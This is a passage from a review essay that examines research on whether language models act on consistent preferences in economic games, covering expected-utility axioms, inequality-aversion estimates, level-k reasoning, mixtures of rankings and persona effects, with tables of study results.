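Much of this evidence comes from models that answered without reasoning first. *Sparks of Rationality* compares models with and without reasoning on the four axioms behind expected utility. To test completeness, the experimenters checked whether swapping the order of two options changed the answer. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble paying $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent player should switch to the gamble once and never back. To test independence, they checked whether mixing two gambles with the same third gamble changed which one the model preferred.

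Across several model families, models that reasoned before choosing complied with the axioms more often. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, it chose between gambles and sure amounts almost exactly by expected value, and its fitted utility for money was close to linear. Without reasoning, many models hardly responded to expected value, and some became more willing to accept a coin flip as the possible loss grew.

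This is the best reply to the evidence from older models, and it suggests that at least some of their failures came from not working out the problem. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the models to maximize their money. Passing these tests shows that a model can consistently pursue a stated goal, whereas the skeptic asks whether it has a goal when nobody states one. The tests of completeness and transitivity are more informative here because they didn't always state a goal. In the study's later gambles, the prompt stated no goal either, and the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected money.

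Other results in the study are less favorable. The experimenters asked each model for the lowest price at which it would sell a mug or a notebook and, in a separate prompt, the highest price it would pay for one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but every model tested did the opposite on average. A trader could use this as a two-step money pump by repeatedly buying the item from the model at its low selling price and selling it back at the higher buying price.

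The written reasoning can also look more like a search for the expected answer than a comparison of outcomes. When the experimenters asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, its reasoning went back and forth over whether an AI can receive money and what the user might be testing. It concluded that the right answer was "Indifferent", but the model then answered that it preferred the $30. One transcript proves little, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this one shows how a model can make a sensible choice without a stable reason for it.

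### One dollar value for each item

Analyzing a game often requires the sizes of utilities as well as their order. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotel rooms fit one set of dollar values. Each prompt described a person's preferences. Some then asked for the most this person would pay for an item. Others gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

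The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most 300 dollars for room X and 220 for room Y, and the listed prices are 250 and 200. X then leaves the person 50 dollars better off and Y only 20, so Y would have to be 30 dollars cheaper to match X. If the model answers 10 dollars when asked directly how much cheaper Y would have to be, no single pair of values for the rooms fits all three answers.

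Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They then chose the item values that minimized the total error. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices. The last two columns show how often, in 48 direct comparisons per model, the two methods gave significantly different answers and how often they clearly favored opposite options.

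| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Methods differ | Methods favor opposite options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
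| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

Ford and colleagues divided each model's answers into nine groups, one for each combination of item type and described person. For five of the models, they could reject the hypothesis that a single set of dollar values explained the answers in each of the nine groups. For Qwen, they could reject it in only four, but this doesn't make Qwen the most consistent, because its error for hotels was the largest of all, and systematic inconsistency is harder to detect when answers vary more from one try to the next.

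The audit is weaker evidence against a stable ranking of options than against stable strengths of preference. The two methods often disagreed about how much better one option was, but they clearly disagreed about which was better in at most an eighth of the comparisons. Strength of preference matters in games such as the stag hunt, where the player has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

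The result also depends on assuming that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which isn't true for a person on a tight budget. The models were judging what someone else would pay, so the errors may come from misjudging that person and not from any preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how an interviewer asks for them, so it is still unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they were estimating.

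## The view that moves reflect a utility function plus errors

Between these two positions, some researchers treat a language-model agent much as economists treat a person in a laboratory. They argue that within one fixed context the agent has preferences that an analyst can estimate and use. They explain departures from those preferences as the result of noisy choices, misjudgments of the other player or bad planning. This view is compatible with many of the inconsistencies that skeptics report, because a player can have a goal and still make mistakes in pursuing it. But the analyst must decide how much of each move to attribute to preference rather than error.

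### An estimated dislike of inequality

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. Each model played a variant of the dictator game in which it offered another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player accepted, they split the pot as offered, and if not, the model kept everything. A refusal couldn't hurt the model, so a selfish player would offer nothing.

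As a check, eight of the models also played a game in which they divided the pot into two parts and the other player picked one. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally in this game, and all eight came close to doing so. In the dictator game, most models still offered about half, although they could have kept everything. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the model's role often did. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1 percent when it was advising the player. It offered about 16 percent when the prompt addressed it directly, and about 44 percent when the prompt described two players and told it to act as one of them.

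To turn the offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999:

*U*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *g* max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *j* max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the player keeps. The weight *g* (for guilt) measures how much the player dislikes having more than the other player, and *j* (for jealousy) how much the player dislikes having less. Cook and colleagues call these weights *α* and *β*. They modeled errors with the logit choice rule and estimated both weights and the amount of noise. The table converts their estimates from logarithms. The figures for people come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, as Cook and colleagues report it.

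| Player | Dislike of being ahead (*g*) | Dislike of being behind (*j*) |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| **Phi 4** | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| **Mistral Small 3.1** | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| **Phi 4 Reasoning** | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| **Mistral v0.3** | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| **Phi 4 Reasoning Plus** | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 2.6 | 2.3 |
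| **OLMo 2** | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Every other model except Maverick appears to be much more averse to being ahead than people are.

Under the formula, when an offer is below an equal split, raising it by one percent of the pot costs the player one percent and narrows the gap by two, so a higher offer is better whenever *g* is above one half. Above an equal split, a higher offer is always worse. An error-free player therefore offers either nothing or exactly half (unless *g* is exactly one half), and the analyst must treat every other offer as a mistake. The weight *j* only affects the value of offers above half, which an error-free player never makes, so the estimates of *j* depend entirely on mistakes.

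Cook and colleagues consider the models' preferences consistent, partly because the estimated noise is small. But the noise looks larger when we convert it into choices. With Phi 4's estimates and offers in steps of 10 percent, the fitted rule produces an equal split only about 42 percent of the time, so more than half of the predicted offers are errors. It produces an offer of 40 percent about 22 percent of the time and one of 30 percent about 12 percent of the time.

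Some of the generosity may also come from misunderstanding the rules. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by saying that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where the proposer loses its share if the other player refuses, but in this game the proposer keeps the whole pot after a refusal. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it explained its low offers by assuming the other player would accept something rather than nothing. If such confusion is common, *g* partly measures a false belief about the rules.

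### Hiding the social setting

Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader offers to sell a position at a discount. If the buyer accepts, the trader gets the discounted price; if not, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as in the dictator game, but offers generally moved toward zero, and both Llama 4 models stopped offering any discount.

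The middle view is compatible with this result, because it only claims that preferences are stable within a context. An equal split is also a less obvious standard of fairness when the trader already owns the position. Another explanation, suggested by the models' written reasoning, is that the disguise kept them from recalling research on dictator games. If so, their generous offers in the original version might partly reproduce what they had read about human subjects.

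Telling the models to act as particular people had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional personas and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between the personas explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent for each of the other six models.

They also changed the models' offers by altering the network's internal activity. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in activity between the two. They then added a multiple of this difference to the network's activity while the model was choosing. Shifting the activity toward "rational" lowered offers in the dictator game, and shifting it toward "fair" moved them closer to half. A large enough shift toward "fair" made even Gemma 3 offer a substantial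 share.

The direction came only from pairs of prompts about the currency trade, but it carried over to a different version of the game. This is some evidence that the model uses the same internal feature in both versions. That feature may not be a preference, though. The prompts named the behavior that Cook and colleagues wanted, so adding the direction may work like a hidden instruction.

### Patience in a job search

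The approach worked less well when the models had to plan ahead. In a job-search task that the economist John McCall introduced in 1970, an unemployed worker receives a benefit *b* each day, along with a job offer at some wage *w*. The worker can take the job permanently or wait for another offer. A consistent worker has a reservation wage *w*\*, accepting anything above it and rejecting anything below. If a payment tomorrow is worth *δ* times the same payment today, the reservation wage satisfies

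*w*\* − *b* = *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × E[max(*w* − *w*\*, 0)],

where E is the average over possible offers. The left side is what the worker gives up today by waiting, and the right side is the expected gain from better offers later. Suppose the benefit is 100 dollars and each offer is equally likely to be 120 or 200. A worker who is indifferent about taking 120 gives up 20 dollars by waiting, while the next offer will on average be 40 dollars better. The equation then gives *δ* = 1/3, so a worker who accepts 120 has a *δ* of at most one third.

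Cook and colleagues varied the unemployment benefit, the distribution of wages and a daily risk of dying. For each set of values, they checked whether a model switched from mostly rejecting offers to mostly accepting them at some wage, called the reservation wage, and whether any *δ* between 0 and 1 explained that wage. Larger models usually had a reservation wage, but it was often lower than the unemployment benefit, which no *δ* can explain. Gemma 3 had a reservation wage in 1,080 experiments, and some *δ* fitted 874 of them, while Phi 4 Reasoning Plus had one in 618, and some *δ* fitted 273. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer, and no *δ* explained its behavior.

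Even where a *δ* existed, it was unstable. The averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, far below the usual estimates for people, and varied widely between experiments with the same model and wording. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of an asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimate by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. Steering the network worked on Phi 4 but had no effect on Gemma 3.

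A low *δ* here probably reflects poor planning or a rule of thumb, so it would be a mistake to call these models impatient. The basic prompt told them to maximize lifetime income, so only the risk of dying gave them a reason to discount the future. Their reservation wages hardly responded to that risk, although a worker who plans ahead should accept lower wages when death is more likely.

### Noise and depth of reasoning in thirteen games

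In games with a real opponent, a player can also fail to think through what the opponent will do. Economists often describe this with level-*k* models. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent and might choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with noisy choice in a model called truncated quantal response equilibrium. A level-*k* player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. It uses the logit rule with precision *γk*, so deeper reasoners make fewer errors. The share of players at level *k* is *τ*ᵏ*e*^(−*τ*)/*k*!, where *τ* is the average level. Jia and colleagues ran 22 language models 30 times on each of 13 one-shot games and estimated *τ* and *γ* separately for each game.

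The estimates of *τ* varied widely within a single model. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in a basic zero-sum game, which implies that it almost never played at level 0. It scored 0.07 in a mixed-motive game with a high punishment, which implies level-0 play about 93 percent of the time. Asking models to reason step by step also changed the estimates substantially. For Claude 3 Opus, it raised *τ* from 1.13 to 4.26 in the zero-sum game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperation game.

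Jia and colleagues treated a player's own payoff as its utility. Under that assumption, as in quantal response equilibrium with selfish players, the predicted rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma never exceeds one half. If a model always cooperated because it valued the other player's points, the method's closest fit would be random choice. The mixed-motive category includes games of this kind, so o1's low scores may come from social preferences rather than shallow reasoning.

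### Weights on the other player's payoff

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) add social preferences to the utility function and let them change from round to round. An agent's utility is its own payoff, plus *θ* times the others' payoffs, minus a penalty with weight *γ* (unrelated to the precision above) for acting differently from the others.

They applied this to Gemini Pro agents in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total production lowers the price. With two firms, firm 1's payoff is 15*x*₁ − *x*₁(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the quantities each firm produces. Two selfish firms would each produce 5, while each producing 3.75 maximizes their combined payoff. If *γ* is zero, firm 1's utility is highest when 15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *θx*₂ = 0. Yao and colleagues solved this equation for *θ* in each round.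 When agent 1 cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, agent 1's *θ* was 0.4. By the fifth round both agents produced 3.75, which corresponds to a *θ* of 1.

Yao and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust. But in the last round of another run, an agent returned to the selfish best reply, which gives a *θ* of zero. An agent that valued its partner's payoff would still value it in the last round. The pattern fits a selfish player who cooperates as long as doing so can bring gains in later rounds. It may also reflect the instructions. The example prompt for cooperative play, written for a bidding game, included an explanation of the advantage of low bids and instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents instructed to consider only the current round converged on the Nash equilibrium.

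### Several rankings in one model

The mixture of rankings that might explain cycles in models' choices also belongs to the middle view, because each ranking is coherent even when the answers are not. Suppose a model has three rankings and draws each with probability one third:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

The model then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. An analyst who records only the majority answers sees a cycle, even though every ranking the model used was transitive.

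Choice data could disprove this idea. No single ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking drawn agrees with at most two of the three comparisons. The rates at which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can therefore add up to at most 2. If a model made each of these choices 80 percent of the time, the rates would add up to 2.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain them.

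*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* estimates such mixtures with errors added. The predicted probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

Σₖ *π*ₖ [*α*ₖ/2 + (1 − *α*ₖ) / (1 + exp(*s*ⱼₖ − *s*ᵢₖ))],

where *π*ₖ is the probability of drawing ranking *k*, *α*ₖ is the chance of a coin flip when using that ranking, and *s*ᵢₖ is the score it gives to item *i*. The study also fitted human answers to dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59 percent, protected vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common human one.

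When extra rankings reflect poor knowledge, the errors can be concentrated on particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The estimated number of rankings is also uncertain. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but became less reliable with five, and its estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in the driving dilemmas was 4.9. The study also can't rule out a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons.

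None of these tasks was a game, but the same idea could explain a pattern that the logit rule excludes. Suppose an agent cooperates with a known cooperator 80 percent of the time, whether the temptation payoff is 4 or 5. It might draw a strongly altruistic ranking of the outcomes in 80 percent of its answers and a selfish one in the rest.

### From observation to belief to action

Errors in a player's moves could arise when it observes what happened, forms a belief about its opponent, or chooses an action based on that belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to separate these steps in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played repeated two-action games, a simplified poker and a word game with a hidden impostor.

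Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking for them in words and by training a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the hidden fact from the network's activity just before it chose. The probe was more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tasks. Its estimates got worse when a task required several steps of inference, and in longer games they responded too weakly to new evidence.

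The largest losses occurred when the model turned its beliefs into actions. In the two-action games, the opponent chose randomly with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have raised the model's payoff in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

Part of the reason was a bias toward the letter A. The models often chose the best action with a probability above 90 percent when it was called A, but with a much lower probability when it was called B. Including the probe's estimate in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably improve payoffs. When Sobotka and colleagues instead changed the network's activity to suggest a different opponent, play moved in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance.

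The safer conclusion is that the prompt contained enough information for much better play. The results don't prove that the models held accurate beliefs and ignored them. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe with the correct answers, so it may extract information that the model never uses. Estimating the opponent's strategy mostly requires counting, and they found that a similar formula using only the past moves in the prompt did it almost as well as the probe.

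Some apparent errors could also be preferences. In the study's example game, action B earns the model more than A whatever the opponent does, but earns the opponent less. Choosing A is a mistake for a player who cares only about its own points, as the prompt instructed, but could make sense for an altruist. Altruism would not explain a preference for the letter A itself. The models also had to answer with a single letter. For GPT-5.4 mini, one of the newer models in a separate test, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

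### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-*k* models give another way to locate errors, provided that each level leads to a different move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects at every level above 0, so the move doesn't distinguish those levels. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed four games in which the levels differ. In one, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives them, plus 24 points for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, the largest amount. A level-1 player requests 68, which brings 92 points against a request of 70. A level-2 player requests 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

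The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned; in the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the range of the four models' accuracy.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Requesting 50 to 70 points** | 49–91% | 81–91% |
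| **Auction in which both bidders pay** | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| **Demanding shares of a fixed sum** | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| **Five players in a ring** | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet had the lowest accuracy when the prompt described the opponent, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91 percent of the time in every game. It almost always calculated each best reply correctly and then stopped one step too early. The early stopping began above level 4, where the prompts also switched from describing the opponent's sophistication in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may have interpreted the number differently.

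The second condition shows a more serious problem. Models that could calculate a chain of best replies often failed to infer the right starting point from their opponent's behavior, and how badly they failed depended on the game. An analyst who assumed the models' beliefs were correct would mistake these failures for strange preferences or random noise, although the models' main difficulty was often judging the opponent or deciding how far to carry the reasoning.

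Weaker models may not update their reasoning at all during a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a repeated public goods game, four players each received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed paid every player 0.4 tokens. A selfish player who ignores future rounds contributes nothing. People usually start by contributing about half and then contribute less over time, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the prompt gave no fixed end to the game, but they did not defect in a round the prompt identified as the last.

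Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and then keep it. This explanation probably doesn't extend to all models. Yao and colleagues' agents did turn selfish in the last round, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which 25 models did the same.

### Whether stated beliefs guide actions

In medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out. This happened in all sixteen combinations of task and model configuration, which limits how far an analyst can rely on a model's stated beliefs instead of estimating them.

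Knowing the decision of GPT-5 with high reasoning reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Still, actions usually moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations showed clear evidence of this, and only one, Llama on childhood fevers, clearly violated it.

Stated beliefs therefore seem to be useful but incomplete guides to what these models do. However, the data are medical, and a patient's condition does not depend on what the patient expects the model to choose. Beliefs about another player often involve reasoning about what that player expects the model to choose, and Zhang and Sarkar found large errors in this kind of reasoning.

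### Could errors explain anything?

The main objection to the middle view is that a sufficiently flexible account of errors can fit any behavior. Cook and colleagues concede that the Fehr–Schmidt model could rationalize "essentially any observed behavior" in their dictator game. Jia and colleagues used two parameters, *τ* and *γ*, for each game. But in a symmetric game with two actions, the data are a single number, the share of runs in which the model chose the first action, and many combinations of *τ* and *γ* can produce it.

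Yao and colleagues' method is even more flexible, because it solves one equation for two unknown weights at every move. When the opponent raised production to 5.625, agent 1 responded with 5. Yao and colleagues explained this with *θ* = 0 and *γ* = 1, meaning that the agent had stopped caring about the opponent's payoff and was punishing the opponent. But *θ* = 0.11 and *γ* = 2 fit the same move exactly. Such weights restate the agent's behavior in a different notation, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent has the preferences they represent.

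Defenders can reply that the analyst should first settle the utility function and the error model, then predict choices that weren't used to estimate them. A theory that fits every past choice by adding parameters will usually predict new ones badly. Yao and colleagues also propose a testable rule for how *θ* changes. It limits *θ* to the share of rounds remaining, which is below 1 after the first round, but they calculated a *θ* of 1 in rounds five and seven. So the rule is wrong as it stands, even though the weights fit every move.

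The mixture of rankings predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. To test this, the study hid all the answers about one fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until it had hidden every pair once. The mixture's advantage was largest for the driving dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, where the models appeared to use several rankings. This is good evidence that the extra rankings capture a real pattern. But the hidden pairs used the same kind of question and contained items that also appeared in the pairs used for fitting, so the test doesn't show that the rankings would apply to a different task.

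A harder test of the dictator-game estimates would be to use them to predict choices in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cook and colleagues did not run this test. Against a known cooperator, cooperating gives both players 3 points, while defecting is worth 5 − 5*g*, so a player with Phi 4's *g* of 1.5 should cooperate and one with Maverick's *g* of 0.17 should defect. The noise estimates would be hard to carry over, because they were measured relative to the size of a pot and the prisoner's dilemma has no pot. But under the logit rule, noise never makes the worse action more likely than the better one. If the estimates of *g* carry over, Phi 4 should cooperate with a known cooperator more than half of the time and Maverick less than half, however noisy their choices are.

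## Whether a model given another wording or role is still the same player

Using an estimate from one task to predict moves in another assumes that the player is the same in both. The three views disagree about when that is true. A skeptic would say that a model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a business rival has no stable preferences. A defender can answer that the new story changed the game, or that a new persona changed the player, so the two moves never conflicted. But if defenders can always give that answer, no change in behavior can count as evidence against stable preferences.

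### How finely to describe an outcome

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in people. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man, Maurice, who seems to violate transitivity. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between staying home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would then be cowardly.

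Maurice can reply that staying home after declining Rome and staying home after declining the mountains are different outcomes, because only the second is cowardly. He then has four outcomes to rank instead of three, and the cycle disappears. From best to worst, they are staying home after declining Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying home after declining the mountains.

An analyst can remove any cycle this way. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1975 that, without limits on how people describe outcomes, some description will always satisfy the axioms. In the twelve-token example, one player was generous under one wording and selfish under another, and its four choices together violated GARP. If the analyst treats five points under the first wording as a different good from five points under the second, the violation disappears, because no bundle was available under both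 wordings. That may be a fair description of the player. But the analyst could also label every bundle with the number of the prompt it appeared in. Then even player A, who bought more of whatever was more expensive, satisfies GARP, and so does every other possible set of choices.

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but a prompt's number would not. This requires someone to judge which preferences are rational, whereas Samuelson's approach was attractive because it needed only a record of choices. The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but declines when it holds only one. We can't tell whether these choices are consistent without knowing what the guest is trying to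 do.

Philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that reason can't judge basic desires would rather distinguish outcomes by what the chooser cares about. Philip Pettit, for example, argues that people want outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have, which suggests that two outcomes differ if they differ in a property the chooser cares about. Broome worries that Maurice can then claim whatever preference he needs. No observer can check, because Maurice will never face a choice between the two ways of staying home.

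On Broome's standard, a change of wording justifies different behavior only if it gives a reason to choose differently. Betraying a friend is plausibly worse than betraying a rival, so a model may cooperate more in a story about friends without being inconsistent. Swapping the letters A and B gives no such reason, so the reversals that Robinson and Burden found after such swaps count as inconsistent.

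On the Humean standard, a model might simply like the letter A. An experimenter can test this if the liking has a fixed strength. A model that values the letter as much as half a point should give up 0.4 points for it in every game and never give up 0.6. If the letter seems to be worth half a point in one prompt and three points in the next, the supposed liking only describes what the model did.

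### Andrews's fixed roles

A persona changes the chooser instead of the outcome, but it raises the same problem. Andrews's rule is to test consistency only within a fixed role, so choices that differ between roles don't count as inconsistent. Different kinds of decisions, such as buying groceries and investing for retirement, would also be tested separately. With paraphrases, however, the experimenter writes the formal problem first and then describes it in several ways, and any violation caused by the different descriptions counts against the model.

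It makes sense to test each role separately, because an agent who bids at auctions for two clients with different tastes will look inconsistent to anyone who attributes all the bids to one buyer. But it is hard to tell a new role from a paraphrase. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) describe a selfish player as a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. They treat these as versions of one role, but someone else could treat them as three separate roles.

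The rule also has a major drawback, because a utility function estimated under one prompt can't be used to predict choices under another. Suppose a developer finds that a model acting as a helpful assistant gives the other player's points a weight of 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it should then cooperate with a known cooperator, since 0.8 is above the threshold of 2/3. If the developer then deploys the model as a purchasing manager, and this role makes it a new player, the developer has to measure its preferences again. Even if the model chose consistently in a hundred roles, the developer could not infer that it would be consistent in the next one.

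A theory of how preferences depend on the prompt would let an analyst estimate fewer numbers and make testable predictions. If thirty prompts combine three relationships between the players with ten topics, thirty separate weights can fit almost anything and predict nothing about a new combination. But if the relationship and the topic each add a fixed amount to the weight, the analyst needs only twelve numbers (a baseline, two for the relationships and nine for the topics). These predict the other eighteen weights, and the predictions can be tested. In Robinson and Burden's stories, the same feature had opposite effects depending on the topic, which suggests that a rule this simple would often fail.

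### Personas and visible payoffs

Experiments with personas can answer three different questions: whether behavior changes with the persona, whether it changes as instructed, and whether the choices made under each persona are consistent with each other. A model that plays its assigned roles well would meet all three criteria. A model that cooperated when told to be selfish would not be following the instruction, but its choices could still be perfectly consistent. Only the third question bears on whether the player has a utility function. The first two concern whether the person writing the prompt can choose which utility function the player has.

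*When Identity Overrides Incentives* mainly addresses whether behavior changes. It used 53 scenarios about environmental policy, each with four players. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy green or cheap products. In 41 scenarios, all four players choosing the green action is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, all four choosing the harmful action is one. Four small open models each played all the parts, five times per scenario, with and without persona descriptions and with the payoffs either shown or hidden.

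When the players had personas, the harmful scenarios almost never ended in equilibrium, even when the prompt listed every payoff. The green scenarios ended in equilibrium about 75 to 100 percent of the time. The table shows how often games ended in equilibrium without personas.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Harmful scenarios, payoffs hidden | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown |
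|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | 96.1% | 16.6% | About 0% | 90% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 95.6% | 52.7% | About 0% | 65% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

The study concludes that personas suppress play that follows the payoffs. This fits the two Qwen models' results in the harmful scenarios, but the green scenarios are harder to reconcile with it. Players who maximize the stated payoffs and expect the others to do the same should reach equilibrium in both kinds of scenario. Yet showing Qwen2.5 32B the payoffs without a persona made equilibrium much rarer in the green scenarios. The prompts without personas kept the job titles and told the model to act strategically, so the comparison is between two instructions. Perhaps the word "strategically", next to a table of numbers, made Qwen choose actions that look selfish, whether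 or not they had higher payoffs.

Equilibrium rates also exaggerate changes in individual behavior, because an equilibrium requires all four players to make particular moves. If each player independently makes the green move 64 percent of the time, all four do so in only about 17 percent of games. An activist who always campaigns prevents the harmful equilibrium, even if the industrialist cares only about profit. The rates near zero therefore don't show that every persona ignored its payoffs.

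The study also tried seven wordings of the personas. Across the seven, a scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different kinds of outcome on average, and some scenarios produced as many as five. The study attributes this variation to the wording and notes that it was similar in size for all four models. But random sampling could produce similar variation, and ruling that out requires running one wording seven times and comparing the results.

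### Expert personas and GARP

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) tested consistency within a role, as Andrews recommends. Wen told OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a basic agent, a biotechnology expert or an economist, and gave it budget choices modeled on those of Chen and colleagues. Each agent made 25 choices in each of 100 runs. The average CCEI was 0.92 for the basic agent and 0.85 for a second version of it, but only 0.13 for the biotechnology expert and 0.30 for the economist.

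The experts' choices were much further from satisfying GARP, although violations were common in every role. Wen counts 88 violations for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist, compared with 99 and 70 for the two versions of the basic agent. Wen attributes the experts' results to their putting the priorities of their field, such as laboratory safety, ahead of general economic principles. But an expert who always bought as much safety as possible would satisfy GARP, just as a perfectly selfish player does.

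A score of 0.13 is also suspiciously low, since the random choosers that Harbaugh and colleagues simulated averaged about 0.65 in their test. Suppose a player with 100 points always spends everything on the more expensive good. At prices (1,8) it buys 12.5 units of the second good, and at prices (8,1) it buys 12.5 units of the first. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 12.5 points, so its CCEI is 0.125. An agent that scores this badly has more likely misread the prices than adopted an expert's values. Wen's table also lists a CCEI of 0.873 for the original GPT experiment, although Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in all four domains. The result justifies repeating the test with other models and several wordings of each role, but it is weak evidence about expert personas in general.

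### Selfish personas that cooperate more

Han and colleagues ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. Their experiment gives better evidence about consistency within a role, because the prompt line calling the model cooperative or selfish stayed the same while the penalties grew. The table shows cooperation rates under each persona, calculated from their published averages. "Small" covers the two scales where no penalty exceeds 1, and "larger" covers the other eight.

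| Model | Cooperative persona, small | Cooperative persona, larger | Selfish persona, small | Selfish persona, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 28% | 52% | 50% | 32% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 42% | 64% | 56% | 63% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 52% | 86% | 97% | 64% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 3% | 8% | 94% | 76% |
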